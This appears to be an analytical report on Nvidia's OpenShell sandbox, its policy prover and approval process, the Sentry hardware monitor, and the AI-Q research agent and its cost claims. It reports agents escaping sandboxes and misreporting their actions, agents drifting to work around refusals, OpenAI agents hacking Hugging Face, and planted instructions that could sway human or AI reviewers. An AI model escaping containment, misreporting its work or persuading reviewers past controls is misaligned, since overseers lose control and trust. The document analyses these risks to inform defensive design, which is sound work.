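*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the layer around it enforces its policy whatever the AI does. This guarantee, too, is limited to the events modelled, but it covers the enforcing software, which OpenShell's prover assumes is correct. A company would ideally have both proofs, because software that enforces every policy correctly will also enforce a bad one.

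In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) announced in November that the project was switching its policy language to Cedar, an open language that Amazon created for access rules. One reason is that a program can always determine whether one Cedar policy allows more than another. Using the same Cedar policy for both the sandbox and the prover should also make inconsistencies between them less likely. Raman lists the changes to the prover as still to come, along with temporal policies, which could take an agent's earlier actions into account.

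### The burden on reviewers

When the OpenShell developers planned the approval system, they acknowledged that reviewing every proposal by hand is safe but defeats the purpose of letting agents work alone. They wanted to interrupt people only when a proposal adds a permission that the prover tracks. By default, however, every proposal still goes to a person.

Narrow rules cause more interruptions. The rule in the May run covered a single file with the date in its name, so the same upload the next day would have needed another approval. Nvidia's sample proposal covers a whole documentation folder, which saves later approvals but also lets the agent overwrite every page in it. The May change also made GitHub's API read-only in the standard provider profile, so that each new kind of write would need approval. A tired reviewer can approve all pending rules at once with a single OpenShell command.

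The prover does make each decision quicker. An agent might say it needs to upload release notes, but a compromised agent could say the same with a different aim. The prover's finding includes only that the rule newly allows `curl` to send PUT requests to `api.github.com`, and the agent cannot change that wording. The developers left out severity ratings because posting to GitHub may be routine in one job and suspicious in another. The reviewer must therefore know what the agent is supposed to be doing, which is hard for someone supervising dozens of agents.

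Nvidia's researchers are considering letting another AI make some of these decisions. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) argues that permission review fails at the scale at which agents work. The same research group had published a prototype of AI approval two weeks earlier. An AI reviewer does not get tired, but a planted instruction in the agent's explanation could mislead it too. The prover's findings give the reviewer facts that the agent did not write. A maximum policy would limit the damage from a bad decision, because neither a person nor an AI reviewer could approve anything beyond it.

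## How well enforcement is separated from the agent

Nvidia's central claim in March 2026 was that even a compromised agent cannot override OpenShell's constraints. This is right in that nothing the model writes can change a rule by itself, but it holds only if the kernel and OpenShell's own code are sound and the policy is correct. In the autumn, Nvidia added Sentry, monitoring software that runs on a separate processor and makes the soundness of the kernel and OpenShell's code less critical. Almost all the public evidence on how well either product works comes from Nvidia.

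### Why an outside rule is stronger than an instruction

A planted instruction can override a rule in the prompt, but the rule can also fail without an attacker. Nvidia calls it "agent drift" when an agent moves away from its operator's instructions. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists the causes as ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and long-running tasks. OpenShell exists to impose policy restrictions, so it may itself contribute to drift. An agent that is repeatedly refused may start looking for another way to finish the job, so the rules have to be kept where it can't change them.

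The supervisor applies the same rules to every attempt, so retrying does not help the agent. Nvidia describes this on its product page as enforcement that "cannot be influenced by model output".

In a post of 28 September, Nvidia (2026) argued that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, not because developers promised to behave. The comparison is fair. A boundary outside the untrusted code is the right design, but it needs continual repair, as browsers still need regular security fixes after decades of work.

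Rules can be separated from an agent to very different degrees:

| Where the rule is | What separates it from the agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing, because the model reads everything as one stream of text | The model following it |
| The harness | Little, because the check runs in the program it is meant to guard | An uncompromised harness |
| OpenShell's network rules, spring 2026 | A separate process inside the sandbox | The kernel, OpenShell's code and the policy |
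| OpenShell's network rules, 0.1.x | A separate container, pod or host process | The same three, with a stronger barrier |
| Sentry | A separate processor | Sentry's own code and rules |

Nvidia's claim is therefore more credible for 0.1.x, where the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, than for the software Nvidia released in March.

### What the claim assumes

The claim that enforcement is separate from the agent depends on Nvidia's point that the agent cannot access the policies. This is true only while the software that blocks its access works.

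The kernel, the most basic part of that software, enforces the file and system-call limits and keeps containers apart. On Docker and Podman, the agent and the supervisor have separate containers but share one kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could expose the supervisor and its keys, as well as files the agent is forbidden to access. The same applies on Kubernetes if their pods run on one machine. With the virtual machine driver, the agent gets its own kernel and the supervisor stays on the host, so a flaw in the agent's kernel alone would not expose the supervisor. A company whose agents read a lot of untrusted material has a good reason to choose this driver.

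OpenShell's own code can also fail when the kernel is sound. The start-up fault that johntmyers fixed in April could leave an agent running without the file rules its developer had written. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in another Nvidia product, the Nvidia Container Toolkit, that let a program escape its container. That toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors and is separate from OpenShell, so the flaw is not evidence of a fault in OpenShell, but it is a reason not to trust isolation code just because Nvidia wrote it. Kerravala adds that a flaw in software beneath nearly every AI workload becomes a risk for the whole industry. Nvidia hopes OpenShell will become that common.

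The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy because it depends on each user. OpenShell will enforce a policy that permits too much, and an agent can do harm with requests that the policy allows. The policy prover can compare permissions with a written maximum, but the person who wrote the maximum may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the policy. Abinaya therefore goes too far in writing that OpenShell checks before launch whether a policy matches the operator's intent. An agent that cannot change a rule can still propose a new one and persuade a reviewer to approve it.

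Agents escaped several kinds of sandboxes in 2026. Nvidia noted in September that these included test environments at several frontier labs. Nvidia's claim is right about persuasion, since no argument from the model changes how the supervisor applies a rule, but it is too strong as a general guarantee against a compromised agent.

### The hardware layer

Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, the same day as OpenShell 0.1.0. The platform pairs OpenShell with Sentry, which *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as an optional hardware layer. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network processor that handles a server's traffic and runs its own software separately from the server's main processor. If that separation holds, an agent that gained full control of the server would still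 not control Sentry.

On 21 October, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a recommended design for a whole installation. According to *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026), Vera Rubin systems run the models, Vera processors run the harnesses and OpenShell, and BlueField-4 runs Sentry. The October design extends the September one and includes smaller machines, such as the DGX Spark desktop computer, for agents that work outside a data centre.

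The two layers have different hardware requirements. Nvidia says OpenShell can also run on Arm and Intel platforms, according to Mascellino, but describes Sentry only on BlueField. A developer with an ordinary laptop can therefore use OpenShell but not Sentry, the independent watchdog.

### What Sentry observes

In the reference architecture, BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. This is a good place for a monitor because an agent needs the model to choose each new action. An agent that had escaped its sandbox would still have to send its next request along that path, where Sentry could read or block it. In its October post on Sentry, Nvidia (2026) stresses that this monitoring does not rely on the agent to report its own behaviour. That matters because some of the agents that broke out of test environments also misreported what they had done.

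Sentry has two main sources of information:

- **Traffic.** A component called DOCA Tower inspects what passes between the agent and the outside world, in both directions. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy.
- **Memory.** Sentry examines the memory of the container or small virtual machine in which the agent runs. Nvidia says this helps it detect both outside attacks and misbehaviour by the agent.

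According to an AI-generated summary that Nvidia published with the post, Tower decrypts the traffic and checks requests against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. A second component, DOCA Argus, inspects the memory. Sentry combines the two kinds of information, so a rule can require the right container and an approved list of software as well as a permitted destination. Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records on BlueField-4 for later investigation.

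Suppose a fault in OpenShell lets an agent contact a server that its policy forbids. From Nvidia's description, Sentry would respond roughly as follows:

1. The request leaves the server through BlueField-4, where Tower compares it with Sentry's own rules.
2. Sentry checks whether the container and the processes in it still match what the company approved.
3. If it finds a violation, it quarantines or stops the agent.
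4. The record of the event stays on BlueField-4, outside the agent's reach.

This would work only if Sentry had a rule covering the forbidden server. The hardware makes enforcement less dependent on the server's kernel and OpenShell's code, but if the company copied a mistake from its OpenShell policy into Sentry's rules, both layers would let the request through.

According to the summary, Sentry can also use specialised AI models to classify an agent's communications and look for drift. These could catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule against, such as a coding agent suddenly asking about payroll. But a classifier can miss a harmful agent or stop a harmless one hours into its work. OpenShell's built-in rules are deterministic, as Nvidia emphasises, but some parts of Sentry may not be.

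Decryption on BlueField-4 also creates another place to protect. Tower presumably has access to the real keys that the supervisor has inserted and any confidential text in the prompt.

Nvidia says that Sentry operates "beyond the agent's reach and knowledge". The claim about knowledge is doubtful, since Nvidia has published the design and an agent with web access can read about it. The agent may still not know whether a particular server has Sentry, but a good monitor should work even if the agent does know.

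### What "in milliseconds" means

Nvidia says that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds, but its descriptions don't make clear when that time starts. In Gibson's report, which closely follows the company's announcement, Sentry stops an agent in milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. According to the summary of an Nvidia post from the same day, the time is measured from when Sentry detects a violation. The two intervals could be very different, because a forbidden address is easy to recognise immediately, while drift may become visible only after many requests that each look normal.

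Even a few milliseconds can matter if data is already leaving. A connection of one gigabit per second carries about 125 kilobytes in a millisecond, enough for several thousand passwords. Sentry can avoid this problem when it checks a request before letting it out. When it analyses a copy of the traffic instead, it can only stop data that hasn't left yet. According to the AI-generated summary, the classifiers can work either way, so the choice would affect how much protection a company gets.

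Some decisions take longer because they start with people or other software. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company operations, has connected its AI Passport to the architecture. Nvidia says this lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds, according to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026).

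Nvidia also says that Sentry on BlueField-4 raises agent capacity by up to 20%. This is probably because monitoring no longer takes up time on the server's main processor. That would be useful to a company running thousands of agents, but the claim is about cost, not security.

### What was available and what was only announced

Mascellino reports that when Nvidia launched the platform in September, anyone could get its software, "including OpenShell and related skills", through Nvidia's developer resources and GitHub. Mascellino gives no release date for Sentry.

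In October, Nvidia said that the reference architecture was "available now", as Pogorelec reports. A reference architecture is a design, so its availability doesn't mean that a company can buy and install every part of it.

| Part | Status in Nvidia's announcements and the coverage |
|---|---|
| OpenShell | Available as open-source software |
| OpenShell Reference Architecture | "Available now" from 21 October |
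| Sentry | Announced on 28 September, with no separate release date in the coverage |
| BlueField-4 | Early availability expected in 2026, as part of Vera Rubin systems |

The BlueField-4 entry comes from Nvidia's launch announcement for the processor, which gave an expectation rather than a delivery date. According to an Nvidia press release, other manufacturers were due to release BlueField-4 STX, a related line of storage systems, in the second half of 2026. Neither statement establishes that a customer was running agents under Sentry by December. In the autumn, OpenShell was the only protection most users could install.

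### Evidence from outside Nvidia

The coverage of the autumn launches includes no independent measurement of OpenShell's protection or Sentry's speed. Pogorelec and Mascellino both attribute the millisecond figure to Nvidia, and neither cites a test by anyone else. Abinaya also relies on Nvidia's account of the platform. Someone may have published an independent test elsewhere.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, tested OpenShell's recommended hardware and found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera processors as on a leading conventional one. Agents completed their working loops 1.8 times as fast, and one rack could support over 11,000 agent environments at once. Nvidia published these results with the reference architecture. They help show how many agents a company can run, but they don't measure how hard a sandbox is to escape.

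Nvidia's other headline numbers have a similar problem. SecurityBrief US reported the company's claim that its STX storage systems can detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than one kind of existing tool. That figure is for a different product and does not measure how many threats the system misses. On 1 December, Nvidia said that security companies had run their agent safety models up to 20 times faster, but they did so on its Groq 3 LPX hardware, not on Sentry.

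Nvidia says its platform could have stopped OpenAI agents from hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*. This is possible, since a strict policy would block an agent from any server it doesn't need to contact. But whether it would have worked depends on the policy operators would have written before they knew what the agents would do. To test the claim, an outside team would have to rebuild the original conditions, write such a policy without hindsight and run the agents again.

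To test OpenShell usefully, testers would give capable agents tasks that encourage them to break a realistic policy, then report every forbidden action that succeeded, along with the OpenShell version, compute driver and kernel. For Sentry, they would need to measure the time from the start of a violation to the last data that leaves the server, and count false alarms during normal work. Outsiders can run the OpenShell test now because its code is public, but the Sentry test requires access to a BlueField-4 system with Sentry installed.

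## How the AI-Q research agent works

AI-Q, Nvidia's research agent, searches the web and any company documents it is allowed to use. It divides a complex question among several agents. A planner surveys the sources and drafts an outline, a researcher gathers evidence, and an orchestrator directs both and writes the report.

Biswas, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the most elaborate version of AI-Q, which Nvidia entered in two public rankings, in *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II*. Nvidia's team published the article on Hugging Face four days before the toolkit's launch. The standard releases have the same basic design but a simpler planner and researcher.

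### Choosing a quick or a deep answer

A user's message first goes to the intent classifier, a single call to a language model. The model answers greetings and questions about AI-Q itself immediately. It sends simple factual questions, such as "What is CUDA?", down a quick path and questions that need a longer investigation down a deep one. An example from Nvidia's *Intent Classifier*, "Compare the economic impacts of renewable energy adoption across G7 nations", takes the deep path.

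On the quick path, one agent searches and answers. In a sample configuration from Nvidia's guide to building with AI-Q, the agent can call its model up to ten times and its search tools up to five times. Nvidia says quick research typically takes 30 to 60 seconds and deep research takes two to ten minutes.

If quick research fails, AI-Q can pass the question to the deep path. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, it does so when the answer is empty or its last 800 characters contain a phrase such as "unable to find". This check does not catch wrong answers that are stated confidently.

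Before deep research begins, a clarifier may ask the user questions. In an example from Nvidia's *Clarifier Agent*, it asks whether the user wants all the G7 nations or specific ones. The user chooses Germany and Japan, so AI-Q doesn't have to research the other five. The clarifier then asks whether to cover GDP, jobs or both, and the user chooses both. By default, it stops after three questions.

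In the first 2.x versions, the clarifier could also show the user a plan and wait for approval, but this option was off by default. In Nvidia's example, the user asks for an extra section on policy frameworks and then approves the plan. AI-Q approved any plan automatically after ten rounds of feedback. Version 2.2 has no approval step. According to the newer *Clarifier Agent* page, its clarifier can search for background first and asks questions only when the request is ambiguous.

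### How the planner surveys the sources

In the version that Biswas and colleagues describe, the planner starts two subagents, each of which handles part of its job. The Scout runs broad searches to see what information exists. The Architect then writes the plan, which contains an outline, search queries and quality constraints for the finished report. It also runs its own searches to check that the outline fits the evidence.

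For example, if the Scout finds that Germany and Japan count renewable energy jobs differently, the Architect can plan a section on the two methods instead of a table that compares figures with different meanings. If the planner had written the outline before searching, AI-Q might have found the problem only after most of the research, or not at all.

The planner writes its plan in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read easily. In the format of Nvidia's guide, part of the plan for this question might look like this:

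```json
{
  "report_title": "Economic Impacts of Renewable Energy in Germany and Japan",
  "report_toc": [
    {"id": "1", "title": "GDP Impact Analysis"},
    {"id": "2", "title": "Job Creation Metrics"}
  ],
  "queries": [
    {
      "id": "q1",
      "query": "renewable energy employment statistics Germany Japan",
      "target_sections": ["Job Creation Metrics"],
      "rationale": "Finds job figures for both countries"
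    }
  ]
}
```

Each query lists the sections it should provide evidence for, which makes it easier to notice a section that has none.

### The five specialists

The orchestrator turns the plan into focused research tasks and gives them to the researcher. For each task, the researcher starts several specialists at the same time. They all have the same search tools, Tavily for the web and Serper for academic papers, but different instructions.

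| Specialist | What it looks for | What it might look for in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Gatherer | Facts and figures from authoritative sources | Yearly job numbers in each country |
| Mechanism Explorer | Causes and theories | How electricity prices affect manufacturers |
| Comparator | Direct comparisons and trade-offs | Studies that measure both countries the same way |
| Critic | Counterarguments, limitations and failures | Jobs lost at coal-fired power stations |
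| Horizon Scanner | Recent developments and trends | New subsidy rules |

Biswas and colleagues argue the specialists often find evidence that a single generalist would miss. This is plausible, because an agent that searches for the benefits of renewable energy will mostly find benefits, and the Critic makes sure the search also covers the costs. But the post includes no test of AI-Q without the specialists, so it's unclear how much they contributed to its results.

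The researcher combines the specialists' findings into one brief with citations. A model with a fresh context then compares the brief with those findings and restores anything relevant that the researcher left out.

### Why each agent returns only a synthesis

A deep research job can involve dozens of searches, and each may return pages of largely irrelevant text. If the orchestrator read all of it, the useful evidence and its own instructions would be a small part of a very long context. Language models often overlook material in the middle of a long context, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle".

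AI-Q gives each subagent its own context. A specialist subagent reads its search results there and returns only a synthesis, so the orchestrator never receives the raw results. The researcher in Nvidia's guide receives the plan but not the planner and orchestrator's reasoning behind it.

The disadvantage is that each synthesis can lose information. For example, if a web page explains that Japan's job figure includes temporary construction workers, and the Evidence Gatherer reports the figure without this detail, the later check can't restore it because it compares the brief with the specialists' findings, not with the original pages. The report would then mislead readers even though the number is correct.

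### Writing the report and checking its citations

Once the briefs arrive, the orchestrator compares them with the plan's quality constraints, orders more research to fill any gaps, and writes the report. In version 2.1, described in Nvidia's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the orchestrator drafts sections after each round of research (two rounds by default) and uses the gaps in the draft to choose the next searches.

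Ordinary code then checks the citations. During the research, AI-Q records the address of every source that its search tools return. The code compares each citation in the report with this record, removes any that don't match and renumbers the rest. It also removes shortened links, whose destination a reader can't see, and logs the reason for each removal.

This check is a good defence against invented references, which are common in text from language models. But a matching address does not show that the source supports the sentence. Nvidia also exaggerates when it says that every remaining citation leads to a source AI-Q retrieved, because the check accepts some addresses that extend a retrieved one. If AI-Q had retrieved `example.org/energy/japan`, a citation of `example.org/energy/japan/jobs` would pass even if no search had returned that page.

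In version 2.1 the check always ran. Version 2.2 lets developers turn it off, and one of Nvidia's own sample configurations does.

### How the versions differ

Nvidia's documentation for the standard releases does not include the Scout, the Architect or the five specialists, so a developer who installs one of those releases should not expect to get them. Nvidia tells developers who want to reproduce the published scores to use two branches of the code, one for each benchmark.

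| | Benchmark version, March 2026 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A Scout and an Architect | One planner | One planner and an optional router that suggests sources |
| Research | Five kinds of specialist at the same time | One researcher | Several copies of one researcher at the same time |
| Writing | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | A separate writer |

Nvidia's *Change Log* still lists 2.2 as a release candidate, but by 22 August Nvidia had published version 2.2.1 of the *AI-Q Blueprint Helm Chart*, an installation package with the later design. Nvidia's current product page calls the software the NVIDIA Deep Researcher Agent.

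### Code that keeps long runs going

Each agent in the benchmark version often takes 32 steps or more, switching between model calls and searches. Small faults add up over so many steps. If one step in a hundred failed in a way that ended the run, more than a quarter of 32-step runs would not finish. Biswas and colleagues studied records of failed runs and added code around the model to deal with four problems:

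- **Wrong tool names.** A model may ask for `web_serch` or for a tool that doesn't exist. The code cleans up the name, checks it against a list of known alternatives and looks for the closest match.
- **Reasoning without an action.** Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and occasionally stop there, without calling a tool or giving an answer. The agent's loop would treat this as the end of the job. The code keeps the reasoning in the context and calls the model again.
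- **Endless searching.** Every agent has a maximum number of tool calls. When it reaches the limit, the code first tells the model to write up what it has. If that isn't enough, the code removes the tools, so the model can only produce text.
- **Incomplete reports.** The code checks the length of a report and the structure of its sections. If the report on Germany and Japan stopped after the section on GDP, the code would ask the model to continue.

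The standard release has a shorter list. It also corrects tool names, fills in empty search results that a model service would otherwise reject, and retries a failed model call up to ten times, waiting longer before each retry.

Most of these repairs are safe because they affect only whether the run continues. Guessing the intended tool is riskier if a company has connected tools that change data, since the tool with the closest name may be the wrong one. A long, well-organised report with false figures would still pass the report check.

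### How Nvidia trained the research model

For the benchmark version, Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters that uses about 12 billion of them at a time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The examples were trajectories, which are complete records of research runs, including plans, searches and results.

Biswas and colleagues made and used the trajectories as follows:

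1. They collected research questions from three public datasets, about 17,000 from OpenScholar, 21,000 from ResearchQA and 2,457 from Fathom-DeepResearch-SFT.
2. They ran the whole AI-Q workflow on these questions with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly released weights. The runs used real search results and produced about 80,000 trajectories, or roughly two per question.
3. They discarded runs that took too long or exceeded the limit on tool calls.
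4. A judge model scored the completed runs for qualities such as comprehensiveness, readability, accuracy and relevance. After this filtering, about 67,000 trajectories remained.
5. They trained Nemotron 3 Super on the remaining trajectories once, in 5,615 steps. This took about 25 hours on 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or some 3,200 processor-hours.

The post's account of the filtering is inconsistent. It says most trajectories ran out of time or tool calls, but if most of the 80,000 had failed, fewer than 40,000 could have remained. Either the 80,000 already excludes many failed runs, or "most" refers only to the runs the team discarded.

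Nemotron thus learned to do research by imitating examples from another company's model, after the worst were removed. This kind of training teaches a model how to work through a long job, including when to search again and when to stop. It gives less assurance that the model will get facts right, because the judge's accuracy score is a model's estimate. The training runs also used searches of the web and academic papers, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would handle a company's internal documents.

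In the benchmark version, the fine-tuned model powers the researcher and its specialists. The researcher processes four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the planner and orchestrator combined, so its model affects the cost most. The standard configurations in Nvidia's documentation use the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano for this role because Nvidia's hosted service for Nemotron 3 Super was often overloaded.

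### The ensemble and the refiner

AI-Q's benchmark version has two optional additions for users who will accept more computation to get the best possible report. The first is an ensemble, which runs several complete research pipelines on the same question at once. A model reads all the reports, chooses one as the base and adds material that appears only in the others, such as a study the base run missed. A final proofreading pass removes traces of the merging so that the report reads as if it had one author.

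Separate runs find different sources because language models don't make the same choices each time, so the ensemble should improve coverage, as Biswas and colleagues say it does. But a mistake that appears in only one run also counts as unique material, and the model that merges the reports may include it with the useful evidence. Research with three pipelines would also take about three times as much computation as with one. The post doesn't give the number of pipelines Nvidia used.

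The second addition is a refiner, which edits the finished report. Its instructions are to replace vague claims with numbers, add detail about the organisations and other entities in the report, build comparison tables, strengthen causal explanations and remove leftover scaffolding. It can draw on the researcher's briefs, so it may recover evidence that the orchestrator left out.

A model asked for more numbers may invent them when the evidence has none. If the briefs contain only the claim that renewable energy "created many jobs" in Germany, the refiner should leave the sentence vague, but its instructions encourage it to add a figure. Users who turn the refiner on should check any number that wasn't in the earlier draft.

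Nvidia developed the refiner's instructions with an automated method that compared AI-Q's output with reference reports, which Nvidia made by running the same pipeline with only frontier models. The open model's reports therefore benefit from frontier models even when the final run uses none.

### What LangChain and Nvidia's own library supply

Much of AI-Q's underlying software comes from LangChain, which makes open-source tools for building agents. LangChain's Deep Agents library connects the orchestrator to its tools and subagents, and gives it a to-do list and a virtual file system for notes. Another LangChain library, LangGraph, controls the route from the intent classifier through the clarifier to the finished report. Developers can also use LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, to see every search an agent made and the results. If the report lacked job figures for Japan, these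 records would show whether AI-Q never searched for them or found them and left them out.

Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit, an older library with a name similar to Agent Toolkit's, handles configuration, tools and evaluation. A developer can use a text file to assign a different model to each role. To add a company database, the developer writes a short function with a description of what it searches, then lists it in the same file. The agents use the description to decide when to search the database.

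The sample configuration in Nvidia's guide uses Nemotron 3 Super for the planner and researcher and a GPT-5 model from OpenAI for the orchestrator. Nvidia tells companies to replace the orchestrator's model if they want to keep all model calls on their own machines. These companies should also check the search tools, because an agent may put confidential details from a document into a Tavily query, which leaves the company even if every model runs locally.

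LangChain later used a different method to improve Nemotron 3 Ultra's results. Nvidia writes in a post on the collaboration that LangChain's team ran the model on a set of tests, found where it lost points and changed the harness instead of retraining the model. Harness changes are much cheaper to try, so they are a good starting point for most companies that adapt AI-Q.

Other agents can also call AI-Q. Nvidia's *Add a Specialized Deep Research Skill to Agent Harnesses* presents it as a skill for harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, which then don't need their own research software.

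### Running generated code in OpenShell

Some questions require calculation. To compare job growth in Germany and Japan, AI-Q could write a short Python program that turns yearly figures into growth rates. It is safer to run such a program in a sandbox, and AI-Q can use either OpenShell or Modal, a cloud service. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Deployment*, an OpenShell job works like this:

1. AI-Q creates a new sandbox for the job and submits a policy.
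2. It asks the gateway which policy is in force and compares the contents and version with what it submitted. If anything differs, it doesn't run the code.
3. The agent runs the Python program inside the sandbox. Under the offline policy in Nvidia's instructions, the program has no network access.
4. AI-Q saves any charts or tables that the program declared as results.
5. It deletes the sandbox, even if the job failed or the user cancelled it.

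The report should then cite the sources of the original job figures and label the growth rates as calculations. This makes the numbers easier to check than if the model had worked them out in its own text.

Nvidia's documentation conflicts on whether jobs share a sandbox. *Example*, a walkthrough for code execution, says all OpenShell jobs share one sandbox and warns against running jobs from people who do not trust each other. *Deep Research Sandbox Notes* and the August installation package describe one sandbox per job, with sharing only for debugging. The walkthrough most likely describes an earlier stage of development.

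The integration is still experimental and accepts only OpenShell 0.0.80, a preview version. Users who follow the guide therefore probably get the older design, with the supervisor inside the sandbox. For production use, Nvidia requires Linux and the `hard_requirement` setting for file rules, and it treats Mac installations as demonstrations only. AI-Q also can't limit an OpenShell sandbox's memory or processor time, and it won't run a job if a developer configures such a limit.

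Only the code that AI-Q generates runs in an OpenShell sandbox, whereas Claude Code runs entirely inside one. AI-Q's agents, search tools, model calls and credentials stay outside, so a faulty or malicious program in the sandbox can't read the credentials. But the agents read web pages outside the sandbox, and an instruction planted on one of those pages could affect what they search for or write. OpenShell's network rules would not apply to those searches unless the company also ran AI-Q itself inside a sandbox.

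## The measuring tools and the claim of halved query costs

Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit records how much time and money each step an agent takes uses. In its March 2026 press release, Nvidia claimed that AI-Q could cut query costs by more than 50% by using frontier models for orchestration and Nemotron for research. Published prices make a saving of that size plausible, but Nvidia did not say what it had compared. The version of AI-Q that took first place included extra steps that could use up most of the saving.

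### What the NeMo Agent Toolkit does

Developers build agents with many programming frameworks, each with its own way of calling models and tools. The NeMo Agent Toolkit can combine agents from different frameworks in one workflow and measure them all the same way. Its profiler, which takes the measurements, supports LangChain, LlamaIndex, CrewAI, Google's ADK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel.

When a developer registers a function with the toolkit, she can list the frameworks the function uses. The toolkit then attaches callbacks, small pieces of code that run whenever one of those frameworks calls a model or a tool. They record the time, the number of tokens and the text that goes in and out. She can get a similar record for an ordinary Python function by adding one line above it.

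The toolkit also runs evaluations, which test an agent on sample questions and score its answers. According to Nvidia's overview of these tools, an optimiser can adjust an agent's prompts and settings automatically, and a sizing calculator estimates how much hardware the agent needs.

The library continues the Agent Intelligence toolkit, which Nvidia has also called AgentIQ. The measuring tools are just as old. Nvidia's documentation for version 1.0, under the AgentIQ name, already describes the profiler and a command to run it, `aiq eval`, which is now `nat eval`.

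### One recorded run

Nvidia's worked example for the profiler is an agent that checks emails for phishing. A run goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a configuration file that lists the model, a set of emails with the correct answers, and the measurements she wants.
2. She starts the run with `nat eval`.
3. For each email, the agent calls its model to decide whether to use its only tool, a phishing check.
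4. The tool sends the email to the model, which returns a verdict and an explanation.
5. The profiler saves the start time, end time and token count of every call, and draws a timeline.
6. The toolkit scores the answers for accuracy and for how well the evidence supports them.

Nvidia repeated the run with six models. Five of them show what a developer can learn:

| Model | What the profiler recorded | What it suggests |
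|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | The most prompt tokens, and lower quality scores | The models probably fail at calling the tool |
| Mistral Large 3 | The fewest tokens, but the longest and most variable run times | The delay comes mostly from the first call, where the agent decides what to do |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Time spread more evenly over the steps, and strong scores | A good choice when speed or cost matters most |
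| Nemotron 3 Super | Equally strong scores, and slightly more relevant evidence | The best default |

Mistral's result is the most useful because a developer who looked only at token counts would have wrongly expected the model to be fast. The ranking deserves less trust because Nvidia used a small set of emails and its own models won.

### What a question costs in AI-Q

Profiling AI-Q is harder because its planner and researcher run inside the orchestrator, so ordinary monitoring tools attribute every model call to a single function. Nvidia's *Profiling and Cost Analysis*, a guide for AI-Q 2.1, describes a cost report that uses timestamps to separate the calls. If a model call ends while the researcher is active, the report assigns it to research. The report then multiplies the token counts by prices from a separate file and adds charges for searches.

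In what Nvidia calls a typical run, five benchmark questions required about 95 web searches. At 1.6 cents each, the searches cost $1.52, or roughly 30% of the total. The whole run therefore cost about $5, or $1 per question, with about 70 cents spent on model calls and 30 cents on searches. Nvidia does not say which models it used.

Developers should check the price file before trusting such a report. A tool missing from the file counts as free, and a model missing from the sample file gets a default price. The sample also lists GPT-5.2 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives $1.75 and $14.

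### Nemotron's role and price

Nvidia promotes Nemotron mainly as a way to save money. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, most calls in a long agent job are routine, so a strong model should plan the work and a cheap, fast one should carry it out. In AI-Q, the routine part is the research.

Nemotron 3 Super is cheap to run because it uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time. Nvidia also releases the weights, so hosting companies can compete on price. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a short review of the model, gives its speed as roughly 442 tokens per second, compared with 278 for OpenAI's similarly sized GPT-OSS-120B.

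| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 from OpenAI | $1.75 | $14.00 |
| Nemotron 3 Super from DeepInfra | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, median of all hosts | $0.30 | $0.75 |

The second row comes from *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B*, a product page from the hosting company DeepInfra, and the third from DeepInfra's *Nemotron 3 Super Provider Pricing Comparison (2026)*, published in May. GPT-5.2 is a fair comparison because Nvidia's AI-Q tutorial uses it as its example of a frontier model for orchestration. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a company that prefers one of them would need to redo the calculation with that model's price.

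### Checking the 50% figure

Nvidia gave no baseline, models or workload for its claim of halved query costs. It also uses "hybrid" for more than one arrangement in its documentation. In the tutorial, which is closer to what the press release describes, GPT-5.2 only orchestrates deep research. In Nvidia's *Hybrid Frontier Model*, Nemotron handles quick questions and a frontier model does the deep research, which saves money only when users ask many quick questions.

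The cost of the model calls for one question is:

```
cost = sum over models of
       (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)
```

Suppose a deep research question takes a million tokens, 90% of which are input. The benchmark version uses four times as many tokens for research as for everything else, so research would take 800,000 of the million.

If GPT-5.2 does everything, 900,000 input tokens cost $1.58 and 100,000 output tokens cost $1.40, for a total of $2.98. In the hybrid, GPT-5.2 handles only the 200,000 tokens of planning and orchestration, which cost 60 cents. Nemotron does the research for 11 cents at DeepInfra's price. The total is 71 cents, a saving of 76%.

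The saving depends mostly on how much of the work is research:

| Share of tokens spent on research | GPT-5.2 for everything | Hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.98 | $2.41 | 19% |
| 40% | $2.98 | $1.84 | 38% |
| 60% | $2.98 | $1.27 | 57% |
| 80% | $2.98 | $0.71 | 76% |

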